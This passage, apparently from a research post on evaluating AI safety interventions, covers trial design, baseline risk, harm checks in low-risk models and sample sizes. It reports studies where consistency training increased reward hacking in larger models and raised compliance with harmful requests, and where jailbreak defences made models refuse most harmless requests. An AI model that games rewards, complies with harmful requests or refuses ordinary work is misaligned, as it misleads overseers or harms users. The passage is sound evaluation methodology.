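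A clean reversal is easier to detect. If every one of six low-risk models responds worse than all six high-risk models, a permutation test gives a p-value of 2/924, or about 0.002. But this would not show that baseline risk causes the difference, because the team randomises the intervention and not the models' baselines. Risky models may also be smaller, older or from a different developer.

Africa and Mani found that consistency training usually reduced reward hacking in smaller models but increased it in all ten runs on their largest models, which had 70 billion parameters, by 23 points on average. But in those ten runs they tested five methods on only two models, with one seed each. They had also trained these models at a lower learning rate and for more passes through the data, so size was not the only difference. They describe the result as exploratory.

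A team can learn more by varying the baseline risk within each model, for example by testing the intervention in several versions of a scenario, such as with and without a deadline. This keeps model size and developer fixed, but the deadline may change why the model fails as well as how often.

### Keeping low-risk models to check for harm

If an intervention causes new failures, they are easiest to see in safe models, because more of those models' rollouts were harmless beforehand. A side measurement by Africa and Mani may be an example. Their models averaged 0.003 on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests, before consistency training and 0.113 after it, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. In the main text they interpret the rise as more compliance with harmful requests, but in a passage in the appendix they treat higher scores as safer. The first interpretation fits the benchmark's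 purpose. If it is correct, consistency training reduced some failures but caused another kind that had been almost absent.

The low-risk sample should include harmless requests, because an intervention can lower a harm rate by making the model refuse everything. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single jailbreak benchmark, they rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of them, when the required minimum was 58%. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the safety gap and the accepted ones 28.6%, so a trial that used only harmful requests would have ranked the rejected methods first.

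The sample size needed depends on how small a harm must be detected. With independent rollouts and 80% power, about 280 rollouts per arm are enough to detect a rise from 1% to 5%, but detecting the rise from 1% to 1.5% in the earlier table would take more than 8,000. In the three-band example, the high band contributes 2.5 points to the overall benefit, and a rise of 2.8 points across the other 90% of runs would cancel it. With one rollout per run, detecting that rise would take about 1,030 runs per arm, compared with 55 for the high-band trial.

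Checking the effect in low-risk models is practical for a system prompt, because rollouts of finished models take little compute and the same models can serve in both arms. For a change to training, a team may manage only a few low-risk runs per arm, which would reveal a severe reversal but little else. These runs are most valuable when the developer plans to apply the intervention to every model and can name a way it might backfire, such as by reinforcing existing habits or mentioning a forbidden action that would not otherwise have come up. They matter much less if the developer will use the intervention only on models selected by the same high-risk screen as in the trial.
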